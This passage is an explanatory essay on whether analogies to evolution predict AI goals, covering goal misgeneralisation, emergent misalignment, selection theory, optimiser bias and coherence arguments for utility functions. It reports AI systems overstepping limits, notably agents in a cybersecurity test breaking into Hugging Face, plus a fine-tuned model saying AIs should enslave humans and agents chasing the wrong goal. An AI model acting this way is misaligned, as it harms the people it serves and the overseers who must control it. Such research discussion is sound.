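Pope accepts that AI progress could still speed up suddenly if AIs took over AI research or gathered their own training data. He expects these changes to be less abrupt than the arrival of culture, and easier to study in advance. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent technical advances, and expects no serious conflict between any technique and any advance. For example, training on human feedback should still work if developers change how they balance model size against data. Mowshowitz replies that all of these come from systems of roughly similar ability, while the worry is about much more capable ones. He also thinks an AI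 that collects data for its successors is doing much the same thing as human culture.

They also disagree about what counts as evidence. Suppose we start with a 20 per cent probability for the hypothesis that general features of optimisation cause sudden jumps, and that this hypothesis would make the human jump certain. If the jump had only a 5 per cent chance if the hypothesis were false, a Bayesian update raises the hypothesis's probability to 83 per cent. But if culture made the jump 90 per cent likely anyway, the probability rises only to 22 per cent. Pope, replying to Mowshowitz, says that the second case is close to the truth.

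Mowshowitz argues that if civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years and people had consciously tried to maximise their fitness, we would surely take this as evidence against a sharp left turn, so what actually happened must be evidence for one. The logic is correct, but it doesn't show how strong the evidence is. In the second calculation, the absence of a jump would have cut the probability of G from 20 per cent to zero, while its presence adds only two percentage points. "No evidence" is therefore an overstatement, but the evidence may be very weak.

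Mowshowitz also cites Byrnes on autonomous learning. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper come out knowing more mathematics, because they produce ideas, throw out those that don't hold together and build on the rest. Pope's account of culture emphasises passing on ideas, which language models do well because they learn from human text. But progress also requires judging ideas and permanently building on the good ones, which Byrnes thought the language models of 2023 could not keep doing indefinitely.

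In some fields, a computer can check results automatically. AlphaZero, for example, became superhuman at chess within days by playing against itself, because the rules of the game determine who has won. There is no such check for running a business or doing moral philosophy. An AI that learned to judge its own ideas in those fields too could improve quickly without any reserve of wasted computation, even if Pope's explanation of the human jump is right.

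The argument about goals can also be made with Byrnes's preferred analogy, in which engineers take the place of evolution. Suppose an intelligent designer chose every human drive to suit life in Africa 100,000 years ago, then came back today. She would be surprised to find that the taste for sugar she gave people had led them to invent ice cream, that their curiosity about their surroundings had led them to explore imaginary worlds on a screen, and that some took drugs to suppress their hunger. These surprises don't depend on blind mutation or a small genome.

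The comparison treats evolution as a designer that left humans alone for 100,000 years, whereas developers can watch a model, test it and retrain it. The comparison is therefore most worrying for AIs that work for long periods on problems their supervisors can't understand.

### Have humans really abandoned fitness?

Sotala argues that the first premise misdescribes natural selection. He imagines breeding for paleness in a population of 100 moths, of which 36 have the pale genotype, 48 the intermediate and 16 the dark. The breeder keeps all of the pale moths, 75 per cent of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. If every surviving moth contributes 100 copies of the colour gene to the next generation, the pale variant goes from 120 copies to 5,400 and the dark variant from 80 to 2,600. Dividing the new counts by the old gives fitnesses of 45 and 32.5.

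The breeder selected for paleness, and the fitness figures measure how strong that selection was, so it would be odd to say that the breeder was selecting for fitness. In nature, the favoured trait also changes. Dark moths did better when factories blackened English cities, and pale ones did better again when the air became cleaner. Sotala concludes that we should compare people's goals with the specific traits that selection favoured, such as caring for children or feeling sexual jealousy. On that comparison, people still have many of the desires that selection gave them.

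One reply to Sotala is that these changing targets can be combined into a single constant one. Selecting for long fur in the cold and short fur in the heat also selects for the rule "long fur if cold, otherwise short", and some animals do change their coats this way. Fitness as a whole would then be an enormous rule covering every environment.

Sotala thinks AI training is more reassuring because developers can keep the criterion fixed, as they do when they train a model to classify pictures. This describes image classifiers well, but in reinforcement learning across thousands of tasks, "reward" summarises many different criteria, as fitness does. One grader rewards short answers, another rewards working code, and a faulty one rewards cheating. If we should expect minds to want the specific things that selection favoured, we should expect a model trained this way to want each of these to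 some degree.

Sotala also disputes the story about contraception. People limited their families long before modern methods, sometimes by neglecting or killing infants. Foragers have tended to have fewer children than farmers, for whom children are an asset rather than a burden. On this account, evolution gave people several desires, including one for children, and people weigh them according to their circumstances. That weakens the third premise, because there may have been no sudden break. The second premise still holds, since very few people try to have as many descendants as they could.

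Cannell (2023) argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that the human case is a great success. If evolution's score is the number of copies of human genes, humans have done more than 10,000 times better than expected of a typical great ape. Cannell also argues that if intelligence tended to destroy reproduction, we might have found the ruins of earlier technological species that died out, and we haven't.

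One objection to Cannell is that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to others, whatever happens to the total population. Suppose carriers of a gene always have 5 per cent more offspring than non-carriers, but once everyone carries it, its side effects cut everybody's reproduction by 20 per cent. The gene still spreads to everyone, and average reproduction falls to 1.05 × 0.8 = 0.84 of its original level. A large population therefore does not prove that people promote what selection favours.

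Cannell answers that humans are not a failure by any reasonable measure. But he compares humans with other apes, whereas his opponents compare humans with what humans could achieve if they cared only about fitness. Men would then compete to donate sperm, for example. Both comparisons are accurate, so the question is which one matters for AI.

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares argues that if an AI valued goodness only in the way that humans value fitness, as one consideration among many, the future would not be very good. *A lot of people want kids*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies similarly to the point that many people still want children. It argues that some AIs might care about humans a little but would prefer to spend nearly all the available resources on something else. Cannell's evidence does count against the idea that a partly mismatched goal must ruin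 everything immediately, since humans have had such a goal for their whole history, though without the power that Soares has in mind.

### Would selective breeding be a better comparison?

Nobody planned natural selection, whereas developers choose the training data, the tasks and the reward. Some critics therefore compare training to animal breeding. Dogs descend from wolves, and in many breeds attacks on people are rare. Dogs also have lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and they release oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, in response to human faces. The critics expect that humans bred for friendliness with the same care would be friendly, at least within the range of behaviour we see today.

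Defenders of the original argument reply that breeders affect more than the traits they select. People bred pugs for flat faces and got dogs that struggle to breathe, a kind of side effect that Lande's equation allows for. Selection can also fail to change a trait because nothing in the environment responds to it. A tiger is bright orange, but its prey have trouble telling orange from green, so being less orange wouldn't help it hunt. Developers may likewise miss a difference between two models that behave identically in tests.

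Training a network differs from breeding dogs in that a breeder starts with an animal whose ancestors had social instincts, while training starts from random weights. But gradient descent can adjust every weight in response to billions of examples, and it can produce a model that uses English, which no breeder could get from a dog. Networks also tend to learn simple patterns that fit their data, so the number of strange models that could pass a test is little evidence of which one training will produce.

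Comparing training to dog breeding makes a good result seem more achievable than comparing it to natural selection does, but only for what developers can observe and reward. We also can't use it to predict whether a much more intelligent dog would remain devoted to its owner or design a replacement it preferred.

### Which steps depend on evolution?

Some parts of the original argument apply to any search that scores behaviour. Others depend on facts about genes, brains or human history.

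| Step | Does it need an evolutionary search? |
|---|---|
| Several goals can produce the same successful behaviour | No |
| New options can separate a goal from what the search favoured | No |
| Our ancestors had no concept of fitness to aim at | Yes |
| The genome could specify only fairly simple drives | Yes |
| Selection could act on a behaviour only after it affected reproduction | Yes |
| Abilities jumped when learners began to pass on their knowledge | Yes, if Pope is right about the cause |

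Natural selection could not attach a desire to a concept that no brain contained. A language model learns from human text, so it can already represent human welfare and its developers' intentions by the time they train its behaviour. This is one of the biggest differences between evolution and training, and it gives training a better target than evolution had. But the model can also represent the grader and the reward, so training could attach a desire to any of these concepts.

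According to a summary of Pope's *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, evolution could not select against a desire for ice cream because there was none in the ancestral environment. Developers, by contrast, can penalise an unwanted behaviour as soon as they find it, or devise a test for it beforehand. They can't do this for options that neither they nor the model have thought of yet.

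### Evidence from trained agents

Researchers can study the first two steps in trained networks without an analogy. Hubinger and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which an agent learns to reach the door in a maze, and every door in training is red. During training, "go to doors" and "go to red things" earn the same reward. If later mazes have blue doors and other red objects, the agent might skilfully head for a red object instead of the door.

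In 2022, Langosco and colleagues showed this kind of failure in real agents and called it goal misgeneralisation. One of their tests used CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents could still avoid obstacles and enemies, but they often ran past the coin to the right-hand end.

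The researchers also trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered them a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agents tended to go for the gem, so they had learned to seek the colour rather than the shape. In CoinRun, placing the coin elsewhere in even a small share of the training levels made the failure less common. Developers who know which two goals their training data fails to distinguish can therefore separate them by changing a small part of the data, but it is hard to notice the problem in advance.

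These were small networks in simple games, and "keep moving right" may be a habit that involves no search over possible plans. The result therefore supports the claim that an agent's goals can differ from what it was rewarded for, but it does not show that the agent plans towards the wrong goal. In another 2022 experiment, Shah and colleagues at DeepMind used an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it anyway and collected penalties.

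Language models can generalise in stranger ways. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AIs should enslave humans, to about 20 per cent of a chosen set of questions unrelated to code. The original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the researchers kept the same code but changed the users' requests to ask for insecure code for a computer security class.

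Human evolution offers no close parallel to this result. The model had learned from human text what kind of character would secretly write unsafe code, and a small amount of further training seems to have drawn on that knowledge. What such a model learned in pretraining, and how its later training examples present the behaviour, are more useful for predicting what it will do than how evolution shaped human tastes.

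## Does either process maximise a single quantity?

Biologists have disagreed for almost a century about whether natural selection maximises anything, although in the argument from human evolution it is a search for inclusive fitness alone. Developers write down an objective for training, which makes it look simpler than natural selection, but the updates follow that objective only approximately, and developers change it from one stage to the next.

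### Fisher's fundamental theorem

In 1930 the geneticist Ronald Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which links the rise in average fitness to the variation in fitness. For a population with separate generations, it gives

$$\Delta_F \bar W = \frac{\sigma_A^2}{\bar W}$$

Here $\bar W$ is average fitness and $\sigma_A^2$ is the additive genetic variance in fitness. In the earlier example of two equally common types with fitnesses of 1.0 and 1.1, the variance in fitness is 0.0025, so average fitness should rise by 0.0025/1.05, or about 0.0024. It does: the fitter type grows to 52.4 per cent of the population, which raises the average from 1.05 to 1.0524.

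Fisher himself constructed an example in which average fitness falls, although his theorem seems to rule this out because a variance can't be negative. In 1972 George Price proposed that the two are consistent because the theorem covers only part of the change in average fitness. Each gene variant has an average effect, roughly the difference that one more copy would make to a random individual's fitness. The theorem gives the rise in average fitness that the new gene frequencies would cause if those average effects stayed the same.

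Natural selection often doesn't maximise average fitness. Suppose a fraction x of a population is greedy and uses up a shared food supply. Restrained individuals leave 2 − x offspring and greedy ones leave 2.2 − x. When half the population is greedy, the fitnesses are 1.5 and 1.7, with an average of 1.6 and a variance of 0.01. Fisher's theorem gives a rise of 0.00625, the variance divided by the average. But the greedy share also grows by 0.03125, which lowers everyone's fitness by the same amount, so average fitness falls by 0.025. Greed keeps spreading, and average fitness falls from 2 when nobody is greedy to 1.2 when everybody is.

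Birch argues in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* that we therefore can't describe Fisher's quantity as the change due to natural selection. In the example, selection itself made greed more common and so caused the loss that the theorem leaves out. The philosopher Samir Okasha has suggested reading the theorem more narrowly, as describing selection in a constant environment. This works only if "environment" includes the frequencies of other genes. Birch replies that selection usually can't act without changing those frequencies, so the narrower claim only restates that average fitness rises when such effects are absent.

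Average fitness rises reliably in some simple models with one gene, random mating and a fixed fitness for each combination of variants. In 1964 Patrick Moran showed that it can fall when two genes interact, even with fixed fitnesses, because sexual reproduction breaks up good combinations. *Wright’s Adaptive Landscape, Fisher’s Fundamental Theorem* points out that even when average fitness rises, the population doesn't usually change in the direction that would raise it fastest.

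### Rock, paper, scissors and lizards

Rock-paper-scissors is a more extreme example of this conflict. Suppose each type's growth rate is the share of the population it beats minus the share that beats it. With 50 per cent rock, 30 per cent paper and 20 per cent scissors, the growth rates are −0.1, +0.3 and −0.2. The population's average growth rate is zero for this and any other mix, because one type's gain is another's loss. But the variance of the growth rates here is 0.04. By Fisher's accounting, selection adds 0.04 to average fitness per unit of time, while the changing mix of opponents reduces it by the same amount.

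The three growth rates also add up to zero. Under the replicator equation, a type's growth rate is the rate of change of the logarithm of its frequency, so the product of the three frequencies never changes. Here it is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03. The population therefore moves round a closed curve and never reaches the even mix, where the product would be 0.037.

Male side-blotched lizards in California play a version of this game. Orange-throated males hold large territories with many females and can dominate blue-throated males. Blue-throated males guard their females closely, which gives them an advantage over yellow-throated males. Yellow-throated males hold no territory and mate secretly with females in the orange males' territories. Barry Sinervo found that orange males were the most common for a year or two, then yellow, then blue, then orange again (The New York Times, 2026).

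The real lizard populations would probably stop cycling if conditions stayed constant. Friedman, Magnani and colleagues (2017), in *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity*, analysed long-term counts from a natural population and from three populations that researchers had started with different mixes of colours. They confirmed that each colour has an advantage when the one it beats is common. They also found that each colour does worst when it is common, which moves the population towards a stable mix. At constant temperature and population density, it would reach about 38 per cent orange, 40 per cent blue and 22 per cent yellow within eight years. But changes in temperature and density shift the stable mix every year, so the population keeps cycling, with each cycle lasting four to five years.

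Those percentages assume that each colour has its own gene variant. Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026), in *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, found only two variants. All 44 orange males in their sample had two copies of one variant, while 42 of 45 blue males had at least one copy of the other. They estimate that about 91 per cent of yellow males also have at least one copy of this second variant. They propose that a male with the second variant becomes yellow if he can't get a territory. The percentages may therefore need revising, but each colour's fitness still depends on which rivals are common.

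### When is an update rule the gradient of something?

There is a simple test for whether a rule of motion is the gradient of some hidden quantity. Suppose the rule moves the point (x, y) with velocity (F, G). If F and G are the slopes of a smooth function in the x and y directions, then

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial y} = \frac{\partial G}{\partial x}$$

because both sides are the same second derivative of that function. On a region without holes, the converse also holds, so a rule that passes the test everywhere is the gradient of something. With more parameters, every pair has to pass.

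The rule (y, −x) fails, since the left side is 1 and the right side is −1. The squared distance from the origin changes at the rate 2xy − 2yx = 0, so the point circles the origin for ever. As with the cycles in rock-paper-scissors, no fixed function can increase all the way round. A program that follows the rule in steps of size 0.1 spirals outward, since each step takes it 0.5 per cent further from the origin.

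This rule arises when two players each follow their own gradient. One player controls x and tries to raise the product xy, while the other controls y and tries to lower it. The first player's slope is y and the second's is −x. Each always moves in the direction that improves its own score, but with very small steps the point (x, y) circles the origin, so neither player makes lasting progress.

Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025), in *Disc Game Dynamics*, explain that only narrow classes of games reduce exactly to optimisation. Most games combine a part that climbs, as optimisation does, with a part that circulates. In two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, strategies that are always worse than another die out under the replicator equation, and the population then circulates among the rest. The strategies' frequencies, averaged over a long time, approach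 an equilibrium, but the population at any given moment need not be close to it.

A process can fail the test and still reduce the loss. The population with a covariance of −0.8 on the bowl $L = a^2 + 3b^2$ moves in the direction (−2a + 4.8b, 1.6a − 6b). The cross-derivatives, 4.8 and 1.6, are unequal, so this direction is not an ordinary gradient. The loss still falls everywhere except at the minimum, because the covariance changes the direction of movement but never makes it point uphill.

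### Do organisms act as if they were maximising fitness?

Average fitness can fall while every individual does the best it can. In the greedy population, an individual leaves 0.2 more offspring by being greedy, whatever the others do. Biologists who study animal behaviour usually mean this individual kind of maximising when they treat an animal as if it were trying to maximise its fitness.

The biologist Alan Grafen set out to give this practice a mathematical foundation. He compared the Price equation, which tracks gene frequencies in a population, with a description of the population as an optimisation problem of the kind economists use, in which an individual picks the best option from a set. Grafen proved, under certain assumptions, that all individuals have the best available trait if and only if two conditions hold: selection would not change the frequency of any possible gene, and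 no available alternative trait would spread if it appeared.

Birch objects that these conditions do not describe a stable population. Suppose a gene has two variants, A and B. Individuals with one of each have a fitness of 1, and those with two copies of either have a fitness of 0.8. If everyone starts with one of each, everyone has the best trait and Grafen's conditions hold. But after random mating, a quarter of the offspring have two copies of A and a quarter have two copies of B, so average fitness drops to 0.9.

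The opposite can happen too. One copy of the sickle-cell variant protects against malaria, but two copies cause sickle-cell disease. Where malaria is common, selection can hold the variant at a steady frequency, even though some people in every generation inherit the disease and others have no protection. Grafen's theorem holds here only because he counts hypothetical genes as possible, and selection would favour one that protected against malaria without causing disease.

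Grafen acknowledges such cases but calls them exceptional, and expects "something close to fitness maximization" in general. In *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, Okasha and Paternotte (2014) argue that his theorem gives no basis for this expectation, because the theorem would be equally true in a world where genetic obstacles prevented good design almost everywhere. They suggest instead using Grafen's results as conditions that any good definition of fitness must satisfy.

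Peter Hammerstein had earlier offered a different reason for optimism. He compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before its final one. Genetic obstacles may hold the population up for a while, but later mutations can overcome them if suitable ones arise and the environment stays the same for long enough. Only evidence about a particular species can show whether it meets these conditions.

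The correctness of Grafen's mathematics is therefore not in dispute. Birch accepts that many traits come close to maximising fitness. He proposes that biologists work out which conditions produce such traits, then check whether those conditions held in each case. This is a reasonable way to use the idea of fitness maximisation without assuming that natural selection always maximises something.

### The objective of pretraining

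Pretraining does have an explicit objective. Reversing the sign of the cross-entropy loss gives what statisticians call the log score, and training raises its expected value. Suppose the next token in some context is "yes" 70 per cent of the time and "no" otherwise. A model that gives "yes" a probability of q has an expected score of

$$0.7\ln q + 0.3\ln(1-q)$$

This is highest at the true probability, q = 0.7, where it equals −0.61. An overconfident model with q = 0.9 scores −0.76.

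We can call the log score a utility in a thin sense, since it assigns a number to each outcome and training raises the expected number. But pretraining doesn't reward a model for filling the world with predictable text, which an agent that wanted high log scores might try to do. The training text already exists, and each update changes only the probabilities the model assigns to it.

### What the optimiser adds

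The loss alone does not determine which weights training reaches. Suppose a model has two parameters and the loss is $(2a+b-5)^2$. Every point on the line $2a+b=5$ has a loss of zero. From (0, 0), gradient descent with small steps moves twice as fast in $a$ as in $b$ and ends at (2, 1). An optimiser that moves both parameters equally, as Adam does when the slopes are steady, ends at about (1.67, 1.67). Researchers call an optimiser's tendency towards one of several equally good solutions its implicit bias.

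Frank describes each step of a learning algorithm as a compromise between improvement and the cost of moving. For gradient descent, the step Δ maximises

$$-\nabla L\cdot\Delta - \frac{|\Delta|^2}{2\eta}$$

which gives Δ = −η∇L. A different measure of distance produces a different step and can lead to a different solution. However, this description covers only one step at a time. If we replace −∇L with the circling rule (y, −x), each step still maximises the corresponding expression, but the steps add up to no lasting progress.

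The size of the steps matters too. In 2021, Smith and colleagues analysed stochastic gradient descent with small but finite steps. They proved that, over one pass through m batches of data in random order, its average path stays close to the path of steepest descent on a modified loss:

$$\tilde L(\theta) = L(\theta) + \frac{\eta}{4m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}|\nabla L_k(\theta)|^2$$

Here $L_k$ is the loss on batch k. We can check this on the bowl with a single batch. One step of size 0.1 takes gradient descent from (2, 1) to (1.6, 0.4). Over the same time, a smooth descent of the original loss reaches (1.637, 0.549), while a smooth descent of the modified loss reaches (1.605, 0.458), which is closer to the gradient descent point.

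With many batches, the extra term favours weights at which the batches have similar slopes. If half the batches have a slope of +3 and half have −3, the overall slope is zero but the term adds 9η/4 to the loss. It would add nothing at another point with the same loss where every batch has a slope of zero.

Stochastic gradient descent may also keep moving where the loss is nearly flat. In 2018, Chaudhari and Soatto argued that its most likely paths in these regions can be closed loops, because its noise is stronger in some directions than others. In their analysis, the process still minimises a quantity averaged over the spread of weights, but this quantity generally differs from the loss. Their experiments used small image classifiers, so they do not show how much the weights circulate when large language models are trained.

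Language model developers usually combine Adam with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The combination is called AdamW. With steady slopes, Adam moves each weight by about the learning rate η per step, while a decay rate of λ pulls it back by ηλ times its size. These balance when the weight reaches 1/λ, or 10 for a decay rate of 0.1. In 2024, Xie and Li proved that if AdamW converges while using all the data at every step, the final weights meet the conditions for a minimum of the loss with every weight kept between −1/λ and 1/λ. In 2025, Chen, Li and Liu derived a similar constraint for Muon, a newer optimiser, but it limits how much each weight matrix can stretch its input rather than the size of individual weights.

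### Objectives that change during training

Even if each stage of training minimised its own loss perfectly, the whole sequence may not minimise any single quantity. Suppose the first stage has the loss $(a+b-2)^2$ and the second has $(a-2)^2$. From (0, 0), gradient descent goes to (1, 1) in the first stage and (2, 1) in the second, which raises the first loss from 0 back up to 1. If the stages are reversed, training goes to (2, 0) and stays there, because both losses are zero. So the result depends on the order of the stages, and in the original order it does not minimise the sum of the two losses.

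In reinforcement learning, the training examples change as the model's weights change. But if the tasks and the grader stay the same, the objective (average reward) is still a fixed function of the weights.

GRPO follows a slightly different function, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Let p be the model's chance of passing a question with a pass-or-fail grade. With large groups of answers and no KL penalty, the average update for that question is proportional to

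$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\left(2\arcsin\sqrt p\right)$$

GRPO therefore raises the average of 2 arcsin √p over the questions, instead of the average success rate. Going from 1 to 2 per cent on one question counts about four times as much as going from 50 to 51 per cent on another. Developers who report the average success rate are measuring a similar but different quantity.

The objective does change when developers keep training the grader. The grader is often a reward model, a second network that they train to predict which answers people prefer. The objective stays fixed if they freeze the reward model, but if they retrain it on the language model's latest answers, the objective changes in response to the language model's own progress, much as the spread of orange lizards improves the prospects of yellow ones.

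Self-play has the same feature, since a model's opponent improves along with it. A strategy that beats the current opponent may lose to a later one, and two copies that each follow their own gradient can circle like the players in the xy game. Developers can reduce this risk by training the model against earlier opponents as well. They can also test it against a fixed set of opponents to see whether it has improved or only adapted to its latest one.

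### Does an objective give the product a goal?

Natural selection increases the share of types that are fitter at the time, but it raises average fitness only under special conditions. A single stage of training with a fixed objective comes much closer to maximising one quantity, though the optimiser's biases also affect the result. We can't tell from either fact whether an organism or a model has goals.

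In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) distinguishes the process of evolution from its products. Evolution has no goal, but many organisms behave in goal-directed ways, reaching the same end from different starting points and correcting for disturbances. Their goals can also differ from the benefit that selection favoured. For example, some freshwater plankton move up and down during the day to keep the light around them roughly constant, but selection probably favoured this behaviour because it helps them avoid predators.

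Biologists also need a reason to attribute one overall goal to an organism. According to *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Wilson's review of Okasha's 2018 book of the same name, Okasha requires "unity of purpose", meaning that the organism's traits evolved because they contribute to the same end. Conflicts between genes can weaken this unity. In some flowering plants, genes in the mitochondria, which pass through the female line, make the plant's male parts sterile, which helps these genes spread at the expense of the plant's other genes. Wilson replies that unity comes in degrees, since people also have conflicting aims and we still treat them as agents.

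A model trained on many objectives could end up with one goal, several conflicting ones or none. Even training on a single precise objective doesn't determine which goals, if any, the model will have, because the loss ranks possible settings of the model's weights, whereas a utility function for the model would rank outcomes in the world.

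## Does a trained transformer have a utility function?

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly when a utility function can represent an agent's preferences. Their theorem concerns lotteries, which are options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), lists the four conditions that the preferences must meet:

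- Completeness: between any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 10 per cent chance of X to a 10 per cent chance of Y when the other 90 per cent leads to the same thing in both cases. The same goes for any other percentage.
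- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse. So no outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse even the tiniest risk of it.

An agent meets all four conditions if and only if there is a function u, assigning a number to each outcome, such that

$$X \succeq Y \iff \mathbb{E}[u(X)] \ge \mathbb{E}[u(Y)]$$

where the symbol on the left means "is at least as good as". For example, let a coding agent's utility be 1 for finishing a whole task and 0 for finishing none of it. If it is indifferent between finishing half for certain and a 70 per cent chance of finishing everything, then half is worth 0.7. An even gamble between all and half is worth 0.85, so the agent must prefer that gamble to an 80 per cent chance of finishing everything. The theorem therefore gives predictions about new gambles, but it puts no limits on what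 the agent values.

### Describing, predicting and representing

People who disagree about whether a model has a utility function may mean different things by the phrase. Having a utility function can mean that some utility function describes everything the model does, that one helps predict what it will do next, or that the network represents one and acts on it.

A thermostat shows why these claims need separate evidence. We can predict fairly well when it will turn the heating on by supposing that it wants the room at 20 degrees. But it may contain only a strip of metal that bends as the room cools, and nothing that compares outcomes. A chess program, by contrast, may calculate a score for each position it could reach and choose the move that leads to the best score.

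The descriptive claim is nearly always true. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* summarises an argument for this by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the next action, and define

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the agent would do } a \text{ after } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Over 100 steps the agent's actual behaviour earns 100, and any other behaviour earns less. A program that prints the letter A for ever maximises a function of this kind. So does a robot whose motors follow a random number generator, if h includes the numbers drawn. But we can write the function down only if we already know what the agent would do, so we can't use it to predict anything new.

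Language models usually pick tokens at random, which makes it harder to describe them as utility maximisers. An expected-utility maximiser randomises only between options that tie for best, but a transformer's final step gives every token a probability above zero. If we treat those probabilities as the model's choice, the model exactly maximises expected utility only when all tokens have the same utility. To get a more informative utility function, we have to count the random draw as part of the history, look only at the most probable token, or change what the model supposedly maximises.

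### Must a capable agent be coherent?

Some writers on AI risk argue that advanced systems will have utility functions because an agent without one would throw away things it values. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny to swap a fruit for one it prefers. If it starts with an apple, a trader can swap that for a cherry, then the cherry for a banana, then the banana for the original apple, and keep three pennies, a scheme philosophers call a money pump.

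The argument assumes that the agent cares about which fruit it ends up with. An agent that enjoys trading in circles loses nothing by its own standards. Shah concluded that consistency alone does not imply goal-directed behaviour, since a consistent agent may care only about its own actions and not about the state of the world.

Thornley has a different objection. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem contains nothing about exploitation, and money-pump arguments need further assumptions to connect it to exploitation. He concentrates on completeness. Suppose you can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer the egg. If it doesn't, you have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and your preferences are incomplete.

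A trader might try to exploit this gap by offering you the egg and a dollar now, or a later choice between the album and the egg alone. Since you don't prefer the egg and dollar to the album, you might wait, and since you don't prefer the album to the egg, you might then take the egg. You would end up a dollar worse off than if you had taken the first offer. You can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one you have already turned down. After passing up the egg and dollar, you would then take the album. Thornley shows that this rule never makes you act against a preference if you know the offers in advance, can reason backwards from later choices and have transitive strict preferences.

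Which item you take under the rule depends on what you turned down earlier, so following it doesn't mean you have decided that the album is better. If you had turned down the album and a dollar instead, the same rule would lead you to take the egg. No fixed ranking of the egg and the album fits both cases. A ranking of whole histories would, but such a ranking can fit any behaviour.

Thornley also considers the Complete Class Theorem, which does connect avoiding needless losses with maximising expected utility. But the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it can't show that agents must have them. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four conditions in 2022, but apart from his argument for completeness itself, they also assume completeness.

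A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *There are no coherence theorems* calls the title plainly wrong and thinks the post needs a stronger case against completeness and against other ways of deriving completeness from exploitation. Others use "coherence theorem" more loosely, for any result that links avoiding some kind of loss to some kind of consistency. Coherence theorems exist in that sense, but this doesn't affect Thornley's main point that none of the theorems he examines shows that a capable agent must maximise expected utility.

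A practical weakness of his rule is that the agent must remember what it turned down. A language model that starts each conversation with an empty context could lose a dollar of value between one conversation and the next.

Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence creates a pressure towards goals but doesn't guarantee them. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* likewise accepts Shah's logic but argues that he misses an important connection between coherence and goals. The strength of this pressure depends on what training penalises.

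### A predictor of many writers

Pretraining puts little pressure on a model to have one set of preferences, because the text comes from people who want different things. Some tokens, such as the year in a timestamp, don't express anyone's goal. In the post *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus describes models such as GPT-3 as simulators. They can produce a character with a goal in one passage and a character with the opposite goal in the next.

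A model can make inconsistent choices even if every person it learns to predict is consistent. Suppose a third of writers rank tea above coffee above water, another third rank coffee above water above tea, and the rest rank water above tea above coffee. A model that gives the most probable answer will choose tea over coffee, coffee over water, and water over tea, because two thirds of writers have each of those preferences. The model's choices form a cycle, although each is the best available prediction and every writer's preferences are transitive. If the prompt reveals which group the writer belongs to, the model's choices become consistent. Fine-tuning a model to write as one assistant may have a similar effect, so the argument is strongest for models that have only been through pretraining.

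In a forum discussion called *Does a LLM have a utility function?*, one participant argues that the model's utility function is to return the most probable token. Others reply that this confuses the training signal with a utility function. Developers use the loss to adjust the weights, but once they freeze them, the loss no longer affects what the model does. Turner similarly argues that reward shapes a model without becoming its goal.

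Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made a related argument in a 2025 interview with Patel (*Richard Sutton*). Patel suggested that a language model's goal is to predict the next token. Sutton answered that this is not a goal, because a system that only predicts incoming tokens has no effect on them or on anything else.

That is true of pretraining, where the text already exists, but not of a model in use, whose output becomes part of its input and may run commands on a computer. Sutton also made an exception for mathematics, accepting that developers in some way give a model the goal of finding a proof.

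*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* adds that the human brain can also be seen as predicting its next sensory input, and people still have goals. The comparison shows that a prediction objective alone doesn't rule out goals, though it doesn't establish that language models have them.

### What training on outcomes adds

Reinforcement learning supplies the premise that the coherence argument lacked, because it rewards results. Suppose a coding agent keeps cycling a function through the same three styles until it runs out of time with the tests still failing. GRPO will make that behaviour less likely. If the reward depends only on the final state of the code, training also strengthens the model's tendency to reach a working program from different starting points and after mistakes. This is a reason to expect the model to have preferences about outcomes, at least within the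 tasks that developers train it on.

By 2026, coding agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If an agent takes 1,000 steps and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of an error it can't undo, it will succeed only 0.004 per cent of the time. An agent that succeeds regularly must make far fewer errors or correct most of those it makes, and correcting errors means steering back towards some result.

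Defenders of the coherence argument also point to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such an attack takes many steps that are useful only because of what they lead to. This is good evidence that the agents' behaviour was directed at an outcome, but not that one utility function covers everything they do. An agent might try to pass tests in one project and satisfy a user in another. If training never makes it trade one goal against the other, the reward doesn't determine how it should, and its preferences could contain a gap like the one between the egg and the album.

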